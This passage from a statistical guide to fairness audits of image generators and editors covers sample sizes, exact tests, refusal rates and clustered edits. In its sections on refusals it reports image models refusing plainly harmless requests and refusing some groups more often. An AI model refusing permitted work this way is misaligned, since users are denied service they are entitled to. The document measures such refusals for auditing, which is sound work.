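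The number of images needed also depends on the rates being compared. Detecting a ten-point gap takes 388 images per group when the rates are 50% and 60%, but 141 when they are 5% and 15%, because proportions near 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample. The auditor must guess the rates before starting. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest taking them from earlier audits or a small pilot study. They warn that using a pilot to set the size of the main study can bias the final estimate, and recommend a method of pooling the two studies to avoid this.

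An audit like Hartley and Fisher's would need 47 images per specialty and generator, or 2,820 in all, to detect a 20-point departure from a fixed benchmark of 50%. But 30 specialties and two generators make 60 tests, and a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to about 106 images each, or 6,360 in all, more than five times as many as Hartley and Fisher generated. An auditor who can't generate that many could study fewer specialties, or report only the overall result and treat individual specialties as leads for a later study.

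The calculation also requires deciding how large a gap must be to matter. Singh and colleagues account for this by testing whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, instead of whether it differs from zero. In their formula, the required number of images is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the true gap and the tolerance. If the true gap is 20 points, raising the tolerance from zero to five points reduces that difference to 15 points and increases the required number of images by 78%.

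### Unequal groups

An auditor who generates images can usually make the groups equal, but photographs for an editor or a captioning model may be scarce for some groups. Two groups of n₁ and n₂ images give about the same precision as two equal groups of

2n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

images each, provided that the underlying rates are similar. The facial-editing evaluation with 222 lighter-skinned men and 39 darker-skinned women has 261 images in these two groups, but comparing them is only about as precise as comparing two groups of 66.

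This figure never exceeds twice n₂, however large n₁ becomes. If one group has 20 images, adding thousands to the other can't make the comparison more precise than one with 40 in each. Comparing a group with a fixed benchmark is the limiting case, because the benchmark has no random error. This is why 20 images are enough to reliably detect a 30-point departure from a 50% benchmark, while detecting the same gap between two groups takes 39 images in each.

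Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient allocation makes each group's size proportional to its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). If the rates are 50% and 90%, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so five-eighths of the images should go to the first group. This saves only about two images in 33 compared with equal groups, so equal groups are a sensible default unless one kind of image costs much more than another.

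### Why significant gaps from small audits are too large

Suppose two groups have underlying success rates of 50% and 70%, and an auditor tests 30 images from each. An observed gap usually has to reach about 25 points to be significant. The true gap is 20 points, so almost every significant result overstates it, and the average significant gap is about 33 points.

Smaller true gaps are exaggerated more. If the rates are 50% and 60% and each group has 20 images, about one audit in 11 produces a significant result. Those results show an average gap of about 38 points, nearly four times the true one, and about one in 20 of them has the gap in the wrong direction.

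If many teams run small audits and journals mostly publish the significant ones, the published gaps will be too large on average, even if no auditor does anything wrong. A larger follow-up will then tend to find a smaller gap, and a company might present the decrease as an improvement in its product. Auditors can avoid this problem by publishing every comparison with its confidence interval. They should also base the sample size of a follow-up on the smallest gap that would matter to users, because a size based on the first audit's gap will probably be too small.

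### A test that adapts to the size of the group

Many fairness auditors skip significance tests and flag any gap above a fixed limit, such as ten points. This treats a group of ten people the same as a group of 10,000. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose using one test for large groups and another for small ones. They designed this method for programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, but it would also work in a success audit of an image system.

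The auditor sorts the results into four cells by whether the outcome was favourable and whether the case belongs to the group of interest. The auditor then tests the gap between the groups, which is the favourable rate in the group of interest minus the rate for everyone else. If all four cells contain at least 30 cases, the auditor uses a Wald test, which divides the observed gap by the usual standard error for two separate groups. The gap is significant at the 5% level if this ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

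In small groups, the Wald test can fail in the same way as the usual interval for Gemini's 15 surgeons, because a group with an observed rate of 0% or 100% adds nothing to the standard error. Ferrara and colleagues show this with a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. One group contained only two people, both girls under 18 from a residual racial category, and the model predicted a high income for neither. The Wald interval for the gap between their rate and everyone else's ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points. This interval is only 1.2 points wide and excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant by the Wald test, even though the group had only two people.

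If any cell has fewer than 30 cases, the procedure switches to a Bayesian test. The test starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible set of cell probabilities is before the data are considered. The default is a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four cell probabilities as equally plausible. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each combination is after the data are considered. With a flat prior, this amounts to adding one imaginary case to each cell.

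A computer then draws many random sets of four probabilities from the posterior and calculates the gap for each. The range of the middle 95% of these gaps is a 95% credible interval. Given the prior and the data, the true gap has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way. If the interval excludes zero, the auditor reports a difference.

In the chef's-uniform audit, the cells were 17 and 3 for younger adults and 12 and 8 for older ones. All four are below 30, so the Bayesian test applies. The flat prior adds one to each cell, giving 18, 4, 13 and 9, and the credible interval for the gap runs from about 3 points in favour of older adults to 48 in favour of younger ones. Newcombe's method gives almost the same confidence interval. For the two girls in the census data, the credible interval is wide, from −19 to +49 points, because two cases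 provide little evidence.

### Objections to the prior and the cut-off

The main objection to any Bayesian test is that the result depends on the prior, which the auditor chooses. Even a flat prior is a choice, because it treats favourable and unfavourable outcomes as equally likely, although the model predicted a high income for only about a fifth of people. That assumption is why the interval for the two girls extends much further above zero than below it, even though neither had a favourable outcome.

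Ferrara and colleagues tried other priors based on the model's training data. The upper limit for the two girls fell from 49 points to between 0 and 4, depending on the prior's weight. In a group of 12 men, it fell from 18 points to between 1 and 5. In groups of 210 and 1,522 people, the prior changed the limits by less than two points. So the prior matters most in small groups, which the method was designed for. A company under audit would also have an incentive to choose a prior that favours equal rates. Auditors can reduce this risk by fixing the prior before they see any images and showing how the interval changes under a reasonable alternative.

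The cut-off of 30 is also open to challenge. It is a rule of thumb, and two nearly identical audits could get different tests because one has 29 failures and the other has 30. Ferrara and colleagues checked whether this mattered by counting the differences the procedure found in the census data with various cut-offs. It found 1,159 with a cut-off of 1, 1,118 with 5, 1,098 with 10, and 1,097 with both 30 and 1,000. The exact value therefore hardly matters above about ten, at least in these data, so an auditor could avoid the cut-off by using the Bayesian test for every group.

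A more serious limitation is that the procedure replaces a fixed limit on the gap with a fixed significance level. In a large enough group, a gap of a point or two will count as a violation, just as almost any generator fails a goodness-of-fit test with enough images. The procedure also applies the 5% level to each group separately, however many groups there are. An auditor can correct for the number of groups and set a tolerance for the gap, but the procedure includes neither step.

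### Groups too small to test

Some groups are so small that no result would be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated these "resolution limits" for various overall rates of unfavourable outcomes.

| Overall rate of unfavourable outcomes | What a small group needs for a significant disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 unfavourable outcomes in a group of 10 |
| 40% | 8 in a group of 10 |
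| 50% | 9 in a group of 10 |
| 90% | 35 in a group of 35 |

The last row is easy to check. If a system fails 90% of the time for everyone, the probability that it fails for all 35 people in a group is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the most that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in one direction. For 20 people the probability is 12%, which is too high to be significant. So if an image editor fails at 90% of a difficult kind of edit, it could fail on all 20 portraits of one ethnic group and the auditor still couldn't show that it serves that group worse.

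Groups shrink quickly when auditors combine attributes, for example to study older Black women instead of women in general. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three two-way attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities make 2,592 groups. At 20 images per group, an audit would need 51,840 images for a single prompt, and most gaps would still go undetected. At 93 per group, it would need about 241,000.

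Studies often handle small groups by setting a minimum size and leaving out any group below it. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess the occupations of people in 25,416 photographs. They tested whether the guesses differed by gender or age in each of 42 occupations, and required at least 20 images per group in each test. Only 55 photographs showed people labelled non-binary, with at most ten in any occupation (singers), so the minimum excluded non-binary people from every gender test.

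Yasser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and a separate test on ten singers would have had little power. But the 55 photographs could have supported a rough overall estimate of accuracy. CLIP assigned the right occupation to 64% of all photographs, and at a similar accuracy the margin of error for 55 would be about 13 percentage points either way. Even with that wide margin, the estimate could reveal a very large failure, and readers would see how much remains unknown. It would need some adjustment because the mix of occupations among the 55 may differ from that in the rest.

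The minimum of 20 doesn't ensure a valid chi-squared test either. Each table has a column for every occupation CLIP predicted, which can be as many as 42. Twenty photographs spread over that many columns give an average expected count below one, so many of the tables probably break Cochran's rule. The largest age gap was among guards, where CLIP identified the occupation correctly for 89% of the 159 young people and 45% of the 29 older ones. The gap is too wide to be chance, but the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on older guards runs from 28% to 62%. When the team disabled one component of the model, it classified one fewer photograph of an older guard correctly, which lowered accuracy for that group from 44.8% to 41.4%.

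Minimum group sizes also affect benchmarks. Hartley and Fisher left out specialties with less than 0.25% of recruits. They also removed non-binary doctors from the NHS data because they could sort the images only by physical features. The NHS tables for 2023 have a non-binary column, but most of its non-zero entries for accepted posts are "<5".

### Who benefits from a small sample

With a minimum sample size, readers can at least see that a group is missing. An ordinary significance test can hide the problem. Its null hypothesis is that the system is fair, and a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject it, so a company is more likely to pass if it tests few images of a group. Himmelreich and colleagues call this the optimist's approach and compare it with a pessimist's approach, which treats the system as unfair until there is evidence otherwise.

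Both versions require the system to reach a minimum level of performance for every group, say a 75% success rate. The optimistic version fails the system only if the upper end of any group's interval is below 75%, and the pessimistic version passes it only if the lower end of every group's interval is above 75%. The following results are invented, and their intervals use the paper's formula, which extends 1.64 standard errors to either side of the observed rate.

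| Successes | Interval | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 (60%) | 42% to 78% | Pass | Fail |
| 120 of 200 (60%) | 54% to 66% | Fail | Fail |
| 16 of 20 (80%) | 65% to 95% | Pass | Fail |
| 160 of 200 (80%) | 75.4% to 84.6% | Pass | Pass |

Under the optimist's rule, an editor with a 60% success rate passes when tested on 20 portraits and fails when tested on 200, so its maker benefits from testing less. The pessimist's rule gives makers a reason to test more, because an editor with an 80% success rate needs 200 portraits to pass. But this rule will also fail some good systems when images of a group are hard to find.

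In experiments on standard datasets, Himmelreich and colleagues found that the optimist's score usually rose with more data, but they used the extra data to train the models, which then performed better. Extra data doesn't improve a finished image generator, so someone auditing one still has an incentive to test less. Singh and colleagues make a related distinction. They recommend a null hypothesis of fairness for outside auditors trying to prove a problem, and suggest that companies checking their own systems might prefer the reverse.

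### Measuring bias by the sample needed to detect it

Sample size can also serve as a measure of bias. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, propose ranking systems by the number of cases a test would need to detect the difference between two groups. A system that needs few cases is very biased, and one that needs many is less so. For error rates ε₁ and ε₂, the number per group is

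N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂)]²

where z_α and z_β depend on the significance level and the power. The arcsine makes the random error of a proportion about equally large whatever its value. Changing the significance level or the power multiplies every N by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The measure behaves differently from both the difference and the ratio, as these examples from the paper show.

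| Error rates | Difference | Ratio | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 319 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 2 | 213 |
| 0% and 10% | 10 points | undefined | 42 |
| 20% and 40% | 20 points | 2 | 88 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 2 | 463 |

A smaller N means a more serious gap by this measure. As errors become rarer, N falls if the difference stays at ten percentage points but rises if the ratio stays at 2. If both error rates approach zero, N grows without limit, whereas the ratio can take any value. For the two hypothetical editors with 1,000 portraits per group, N is about 2,460 for the first, with failure rates of 1% and 2%, and 423 for the second, with rates of 40% and 50%. The second editor is therefore more biased by this measure, as it is by the difference.

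It can also change the ranking of real systems. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues applied it to five face-recognition systems that recognised Asian men more reliably than Asian women. One system had the widest difference of the five, at 14.8 points, but also the lowest ratio of error rates. It was the second least biased by N.

The number N indicates roughly how much people could use a system before its bias became statistically detectable. But a difference that is hard to detect may still be harmful if the failures are insulting caricatures. Like the chi-squared statistic, N does not show which group fares worse. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that a different statistical test could change the rankings, and they assume groups of equal size.

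The measure also assumes that the error rates are known, which makes it a poor choice for small audits. The chef's-uniform audit had 3 failures among 20 younger adults and 8 among 20 older ones, which gives an N of 52. Changing the results for two of the 40 portraits could halve N to 26 (2 and 9 failures) or nearly triple it to 150 (4 and 7 failures).

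## Refused and failed requests: exact tests for small tables

An image system can fail by returning a bad picture or no picture. Products refuse some requests deliberately, which is correct if the request is harmful and a failure if it is harmless. In both cases, an auditor can test whether refusal depends on the group named in the request. The counts are often small, so many auditors use Fisher's exact test, which calculates probabilities directly instead of relying on the chi-squared approximation.

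Castleman and Korolova (2025) used an exact test in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*. Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older than White girls of the same age. Of the four image generators they tested, only Meta's refused any requests. They sent it inappropriate requests that should be refused, changing only the race named, and repeated each at least 15 times. They had to use an undocumented interface, and sending more requests might have got them blocked.

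Meta's generator refused less often when the request named a Black subject than when it named a White or Asian one. Refusal was the right response to these requests, so a lower refusal rate means weaker protection. The differences were not statistically significant, which Castleman and Korolova attribute to the small sample.

A small study can miss a real difference in refusal rates. Suppose a generator refused 12 of 15 requests naming one group and 6 of 15 naming another. The gap is 40 percentage points, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.060, so the result is also compatible with equal refusal rates. If the study made the requests in several wordings, it would help to combine the evidence from all of them with the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares the groups within each wording before adding up the differences.

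### Fisher's test on 60 invented requests

Suppose an auditor sends a generator 60 different harmless requests, 30 naming group A and 30 naming group B, and counts a usable picture as a success.

| Group named | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| B | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 48 | 12 | 60 |

The success rates are 70% and 90%. The difference is 20 points and the ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule.

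Under the null hypothesis, every request has the same probability of failure, q. If the requests are independent, the probability that a particular set of 12 requests fails and the other 48 succeed is q¹²(1 − q)⁴⁸. This probability is the same for every set of 12, so once the auditor knows that 12 requests failed, all possible sets are equally likely, whatever the value of q.

The rest is counting. There are C(60, 12), or about 1.4 trillion, ways to choose 12 requests from 60. To get nine failures in group A and three in group B, one chooses nine of A's 30 requests and three of B's, which is possible in C(30, 9) × C(30, 3), or about 58 billion, ways. Dividing the second number by the first gives a probability of 4.15%. In general, the probability of k failures in group A is

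C(30, k) × C(30, 12 − k) / C(60, 12)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes the shuffled deck in the chef's-uniform example. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one.

| Split of the 12 failures, in either direction | Probability | p-value if observed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 25.2% | 1 |
| 7 and 5 | 41.5% | 0.748 |
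| 8 and 4 | 22.9% | 0.333 |
| 9 and 3 | 8.3% | 0.104 |
| 10 and 2 | 1.9% | 0.021 |
| 11 and 1 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 12 and 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |

For the invented audit, p is 0.104.

### Why the other tests disagree

The ordinary chi-squared test gives a statistic of 3.75 and p = 0.053, about half of Fisher's p-value. The smallest expected count is 6, so the table meets the usual requirement of at least 5 in every cell.

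The two tests disagree because failure counts are whole numbers, while the chi-squared curve is continuous. Fisher's test includes the whole probability of the observed split, but the chi-squared curve starts at exactly nine failures in group A and in effect leaves out about half of it. In 1934, Frank Yates proposed a correction that shrinks each difference between an observed and an expected count by 0.5. This moves the starting point to 8.5, reduces the statistic to 2.60 and raises p to 0.107. Yates designed the correction to imitate Fisher's test, so the close match with 0.104 doesn't count as independent support. Software can now run Fisher's test instantly, so there is little reason to use the correction.

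The gaps also make Fisher's test conservative, meaning it produces fewer false positives than the significance level allows. With 12 failures in all, no p-value between 0.021 and 0.104 is possible, so a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis only 2.1% of the time. This rate varies with the total number of failures, but it averages about 2.2% if both groups have a true failure rate of 20%, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary chi-squared test. The chi-squared test can slightly exceed the 5% level, with a false-positive rate of about 5.2% if both groups have a true failure rate of 50%.

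A test that gives fewer false positives also misses more real differences. An auditor using Fisher's test needs 60 requests per group to detect a difference between failure rates of 3% and 20% with 80% power. Some of the alternatives below need only 52.

### Two intervals on either side of zero

The simple 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or 0.4 to 39.6 percentage points. It excludes zero, although the chi-squared test on the same table is not significant.

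The two methods use slightly different standard errors. The interval uses the two observed rates, 70% and 90%, which gives a standard error of 0.100. The test assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it uses the pooled rate of 80% for both groups, which gives 0.103. The observed gap is 2.00 times the first standard error and 1.94 times the second, and the cut-off of 1.96 lies between them.

Robert Newcombe's 1998 method starts from a separate Wilson interval for each group, which is 52.1% to 83.3% for A and 74.4% to 96.5% for B. The smallest plausible gap would occur if B's true rate were lower than observed and A's were higher. B's lower limit is 15.6 points below its observed rate, and A's upper limit is 13.3 points above. Since both errors are unlikely to be that large at once, the method combines them as the sides of a right-angled triangle:

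lower limit = 20 − √(15.6² + 13.3²) = −0.5 points

upper limit = 20 + √(6.5² + 17.9²) = 39.0 points

Newcombe's interval includes zero and the simple one does not, but they differ by only about one point. Both are consistent with the generator serving the groups almost equally or serving A far worse. An auditor who reports only whether the interval includes zero would draw opposite conclusions from the two. Newcombe's is the better default for small groups because the simple interval covers the true difference less often than it should.

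### The dispute over fixed totals

Statisticians have argued about Fisher's test since the 1940s because it treats both sets of totals as fixed, in this case 30 requests per group and 12 failures overall. The auditor chose the number of requests, but the number of failures depended on the generator and could have been different.

Both sets really were fixed in Fisher's best-known example, which *R. A. Fisher's Exact Test Revisited* (2024) re-examines. A woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher's design had eight cups, four of each kind, and she had to pick the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to pick four cups from eight, so a guesser would have a 1/70 (0.014) probability of getting them all right.

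For two ordinary samples, Fisher argued that the total number of failures reveals very little about the difference between the groups, so treating it as fixed loses little information and removes the unknown failure rate from the calculation. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, defend this reasoning by comparing it to a team that wins funding for 100 patients per group and analyses its data without allowing for the chance that it might have won no funding. They find that fixing the total often loses almost no information, and they attribute the test's problems mainly to the gaps between possible p-values. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* (2015), however, cites a loss of up to 26%.

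George Barnard proposed an alternative in 1945 that fixes only the group sizes. Each group can then have anything from 0 to 30 failures, which makes 961 possible tables instead of 13. Their probabilities depend on the unknown failure rate, so the test covers every rate from 0 to 100%. For each rate, it adds up the probabilities of all tables at least as extreme as the observed table, usually ranking them by the chi-squared statistic. Using the largest sum as the p-value keeps the false positive rate at or below the significance level, whatever the true failure rate is. For the invented audit, p is about 0.060.

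R. D. Boschloo's 1970 test goes through the same 961 tables but ranks them by Fisher's p-value, with smaller values counting as more extreme. Its p-value is never larger than Fisher's, so it has at least as much power. Here it gives about 0.064. A simpler option is the mid-p-value, which is Fisher's p-value with the probability of the observed split counted at half. It gives 0.063.

| Test | p-value for 21 of 30 against 27 of 30 |
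|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.053 |
| Barnard | 0.060 |
| Fisher with mid-p | 0.063 |
| Boschloo | 0.064 |
| Fisher | 0.104 |
| Chi-squared with Yates's correction | 0.107 |

Barnard's test has critics too. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) points out that Barnard later abandoned it, and argues that the right analysis depends on how the data arose. Auditors may therefore be able to avoid the dispute by randomizing which group each scene names. For example, they could write 60 scenes and randomly choose 30 to name group A and 30 to name group B. If the group makes no difference to any scene, the same scenes would have failed under any other random choice. The total number of failures is then fixed under the null hypothesis, and Fisher's test is the natural analysis.

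### What statisticians now recommend

Much recent advice is against using Fisher's test in its original form. The blog post *Against the systematic use of Fisher's exact test* (2010) reproduces the abstract of a 2009 paper by Stian Lydersen, Morten Fagerland and Petter Laake, who conclude that the traditional version "should practically never be used". They prefer tests like Barnard's and Boschloo's, or the mid-p-value. The post still recommends Fisher's test for samples too small for chi-squared.

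Lydersen (2018), in *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables*, gives an example in which the choice of test matters. In a trial of adrenaline for children with cardiac arrest, 1 of 34 patients on a high dose and 7 of 34 on a standard dose were alive after 24 hours. Fisher's test gives p = 0.054, and a test of Barnard's type gives p = 0.028. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 1.9 to 34.0 percentage points, which excludes zero, so a report combining it with Fisher's test would appear to contradict itself.

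Lydersen lists a drawback of each alternative. With the mid-p-value, the false-positive rate can exceed 5%, though seldom by much, and tests like Barnard's need a lot of computation for large samples. Fay and Hunsberger (2021), in *Practical valid inferences for the two-sample binomial problem*, conclude that no method has every desirable property, one of which is that the p-value and confidence interval always agree.

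For most small audits, Boschloo's test with Newcombe's interval is a reasonable choice. Fisher's test is still defensible for an auditor who especially wants to avoid a false accusation. Choosing the test before seeing the results matters more, because the six p-values above differ by a factor of two and an auditor who wants a particular answer could choose among them. None of the six is below 0.05, and all reflect the same modest evidence that the generator serves group A worse.

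### When the missing images are not random

Refusals also affect audits of the images that are returned. *IMPLICIT-Bench* sent 5,493 requests to each of four generators, using prompts that left out the attribute under study, such as a person's race. Google's Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) returned no image for 21.2% of them. The rate was 44.0% for prompts about race, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for professions. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 18 requests. Nano Banana 2 refused some plainly harmless prompts on all three attempts, including one about a bartender who had just taken an order.

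Race prompts made up about 23% of the requests but only about 17% of the images that Nano Banana 2 returned, so its stereotype score covers a different mix of prompts from the other generators' scores. It had the lowest average, 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 5, followed by Stable Diffusion 3 at 3.22. The two would have tied if the missing images had averaged about 3.4. Nano Banana 2's average would have been 2.49 if the missing images had all scored 0, and 3.55, the highest of any generator, if they had all scored 5.

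*IMPLICIT-Bench* advises auditors to compare generators on the prompts they answered rather than fill in missing images with guesses. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out the prompts that the generators' makers or filters treated as most sensitive.

Refusals can distort a count of men and women even when every prompt is the same. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of women and men for "a person at the beach", but a filter blocks more of the finished pictures of women than of men. The remaining pictures would show more men than women.

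| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures drawn | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Pictures blocked | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Pictures returned | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The auditor sees 40% women in the images, and a goodness-of-fit test against equal shares gives p = 0.014. This finding is correct for the product but wrong for the image model. Sending more requests would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

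How much an auditor can correct for refusals depends on why they happened. If they are unrelated to who would have appeared, they only make the sample smaller. If they depend only on the prompt, the auditor can restore the original weight of any prompt that produced some images. If they depend on the finished picture, as in the beach example, the auditor can't tell from the returned images what is missing, but can still calculate limits, as with the surgeons whose gender was unlabelled. The share of women drawn would be 30% if all 50 blocked pictures showed men, and 55% if all showed women.

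Leaving out refusals can also hide a difference in a success audit. Suppose six of group A's nine failures in the invented audit were refusals and group B had no refusals. Among the pictures returned, the success rates would be 21 of 24 (87.5%) for group A and 27 of 30 (90%) for group B. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 2.5, although 30% of requests for group A would still not produce a usable picture. Auditors should therefore count refusals of harmless requests as failures and also list them separately.

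### Refused once, granted the next time

A single attempt may not show how a product usually responds. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (October 2026), Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh tested an OpenAI and a Google image model on 1,002 AI-generated faces. They asked each model to make every face look gay or straight and like a member of one of four ethnic groups. With all eight combinations for each face, that came to 8,016 requests per model. They repeated identical requests five times. OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request and granted it on another attempt, while Google's was much more consistent.

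OpenAI's model still refused 1,896 requests (23.7%) after five tries, and Google's refused five. OpenAI's model refused more often when the request included "gay" rather than "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black and White ones. Granting these requests isn't obviously better. Datta and colleagues argue that the resulting pictures exaggerate stereotypes, and both models refused to guess a person's orientation from a photograph.

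A refusal rate after five tries is hard to interpret without the results of each try. A rate of 23.7% could mean that the model always refuses about a quarter of requests and always grants the rest, or that it has about a 75% chance of refusing any request on each try, since 0.75⁵ is 0.237. A user who tries once would be refused 24% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second.

The number of tries also changes the measured gap in refusal rates between groups. Suppose a model refuses 80% of attempts for one group and 60% for another, independently each time. If an auditor counts a request as refused only when all five attempts fail, the rates become 33% and 8%, and the ratio between them rises from 1.3 to 4.2 although the model is the same. An audit script that retries after a refusal has this effect even if the auditor never intended to measure refusals. Auditors should record every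 attempt and report the refusal rate on the first one, because that rate is comparable across audits.

Repeating a request measures how consistently the product treats that request, but it doesn't add new requests to the sample. If an auditor tried 30 requests five times each, entering all 150 results in Fisher's test would usually make the p-value too small. If the product always gives the same answer, the last four attempts at each request add no information. An auditor who can make 150 attempts per group will usually learn more about the difference between groups from 150 different requests.

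## Eighty-four portraits and 5,040 edited images: when observations are not independent

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, by Huichan Seo and colleagues, evaluates 5,040 edited images made from only 84 portraits. Editing a portrait many times adds no new faces to the sample, just as repeating a request adds no new requests. Statisticians call images that share a portrait or a request clustered. A test that treats them as independent can make modest evidence look much stronger than it is.

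The portraits come from FairFace, a public collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. The team chose one for every combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands, which gives 12 per racial group. Three open image editors each applied 20 instructions to every portrait. Ten instructions were about occupations, such as senior executive or cleaner, and ten were about vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair or receiving free meals. None specified a change of race, gender or skin tone.

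Two AI models, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, compared each result with the original and scored it from 1 to 5 on several scales. Thirty people recruited online also rated a sample of the images, with three raters per image. The last column of the table comes from an earlier version of the paper and gives the share of edits that scored 1 or 2 for success, meaning that the editor made little or none of the requested change.

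| Editor | Mean edit success, model judges | Mean edit success, human raters | Instruction largely ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 4.58 | 3.86 | 6.2% |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.85 | 2.97 | 21.6% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 4.65 | 4.12 | 3.0% |

The human raters were less generous than the models, but both put Step1X-Edit last.

### Lighter skin and changed race

The editors lightened the skin in 44% of edits of White portraits, 54% of edits of East Asian portraits, and 72–75% of edits of Indian and Black portraits. They changed the person's apparent race in 14% of edits of Indian portraits and 1% of edits of White portraits, where a change means a score of at least 3, which includes ambiguous cases. The table compares the two outcomes, using 75% as the higher rate of lightening.

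| Outcome | Higher rate | White portraits | Parity difference | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lightened | 75% | 44% | 31 points | 0.59 |
| Race changed | 14% | 1% | 13 points | 0.07 |

The disparity between Indian and White portraits is larger for skin lightening when measured as a difference in rates, but larger for race change when measured as a ratio. The ratio's ranking reverses if we count successes instead of failures. The editors preserved apparent race in 86% of edits of Indian portraits and 99% of edits of White portraits, a ratio of 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule. They avoided lightening skin in 25% and 56% of edits, respectively, a ratio of 0.45, which fails the rule.

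The scoring formula in the earlier version probably inflates the lightening rates. When the two judges differed by one point, the formula rounded their average up. A 3 (no change) and a 4 (slightly lighter) therefore counted as lightening, while a 2 (slightly darker) and a 3 counted as no change. This affects every racial group, but the effect on the gap between groups depends on how often the judges disagreed about each group.

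### Twelve faces, 60 edits each

To test a gap, an auditor needs to know how many images each percentage covers. Each of the three editors produced 240 images per racial group, for a total of 720 per group. The race-change rates by editor were 18.5%, 14.2% and 8.8% for Indian portraits and 1.3%, 0.0% and 1.7% for White ones. These average 13.8% and 1.0%, so the headline figures pool all three editors and represent about 100 changed images for Indian portraits and 7 for White ones. The rates in the earlier version's table averaged 13.5% and 2.2%, and the 2.2% did not match the 1% in its text.

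If all 720 images in each group were independent, the gap divided by its standard error would be

z = (0.14 − 0.01) / √(0.14 × 0.86 / 720 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 720) ≈ 9.7

which is far above the 1.96 needed for significance. But each group contains 12 faces edited 60 times, and edits of one face tend to have similar results. An editor that changes a man's apparent race when it dresses him as a surgeon may well do so again when it dresses him as a politician. The 100 changed images could include eight or nine from each Indian portrait, or 50 from each of two portraits and none from the other ten. The first pattern would suggest a general problem with Indian faces, while the second might reflect something peculiar to two photographs.

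The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike the results from one portrait are. It is 0 if edits of the same portrait are no more alike than edits of different portraits in the group, and 1 if every edit of a portrait has the same result. Suppose each of m edits has variance v. The variance of their total includes m variances of v each and m(m − 1) covariances of rv each, so it is mv × (1 + (m − 1)r). With independent edits, it would be just mv. The extra factor is the design effect:

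design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

effective sample size = number of images / design effect

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Standard errors grow by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22% wider. If clusters differ in size, using their average size usually gives a reasonable approximation.

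With 60 edits per portrait, even a weak correlation has a large effect.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective images per group | z for race change | 95% interval for the race-change gap | z for skin lightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 9.7 | 10 to 16 points | 12.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 104 | 3.7 | 6 to 20 points | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 18.7 | 39 | 2.2 | 2 to 24 points | 2.9 |
| 1 | 60 | 12 | 1.2 | −7 to 33 points | 1.6 |

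The race-change gap stops being significant at a correlation of about 0.4. Even the z of 2.2 somewhat overstates the evidence, because the normal approximation is poor when one group has almost no events. With 39 effective images per group, the rates correspond to about five changed images in one group and none in the other, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.055. The skin-lightening gap stays significant up to a correlation of about 0.7.

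### How large the correlation might be

The correlation values of 0.1 and 0.3 are assumptions. Calculating the actual correlation requires the score for each image, and in April 2026 the project page, *Evaluating Demographic Misrepresentation in Image-to-Image Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026), still listed the scores as "Coming Soon".

These correlations are easier to judge when converted into differences between portraits. For a yes-or-no outcome with an average rate p and a correlation r, the portraits' underlying rates have a standard deviation of √(r × p(1 − p)). If the average rate is 14%, the standard deviation is 11 percentage points for a correlation of 0.1 and 19 points for a correlation of 0.3. Either seems possible for faces that differ in age, sex, complexion and lighting.

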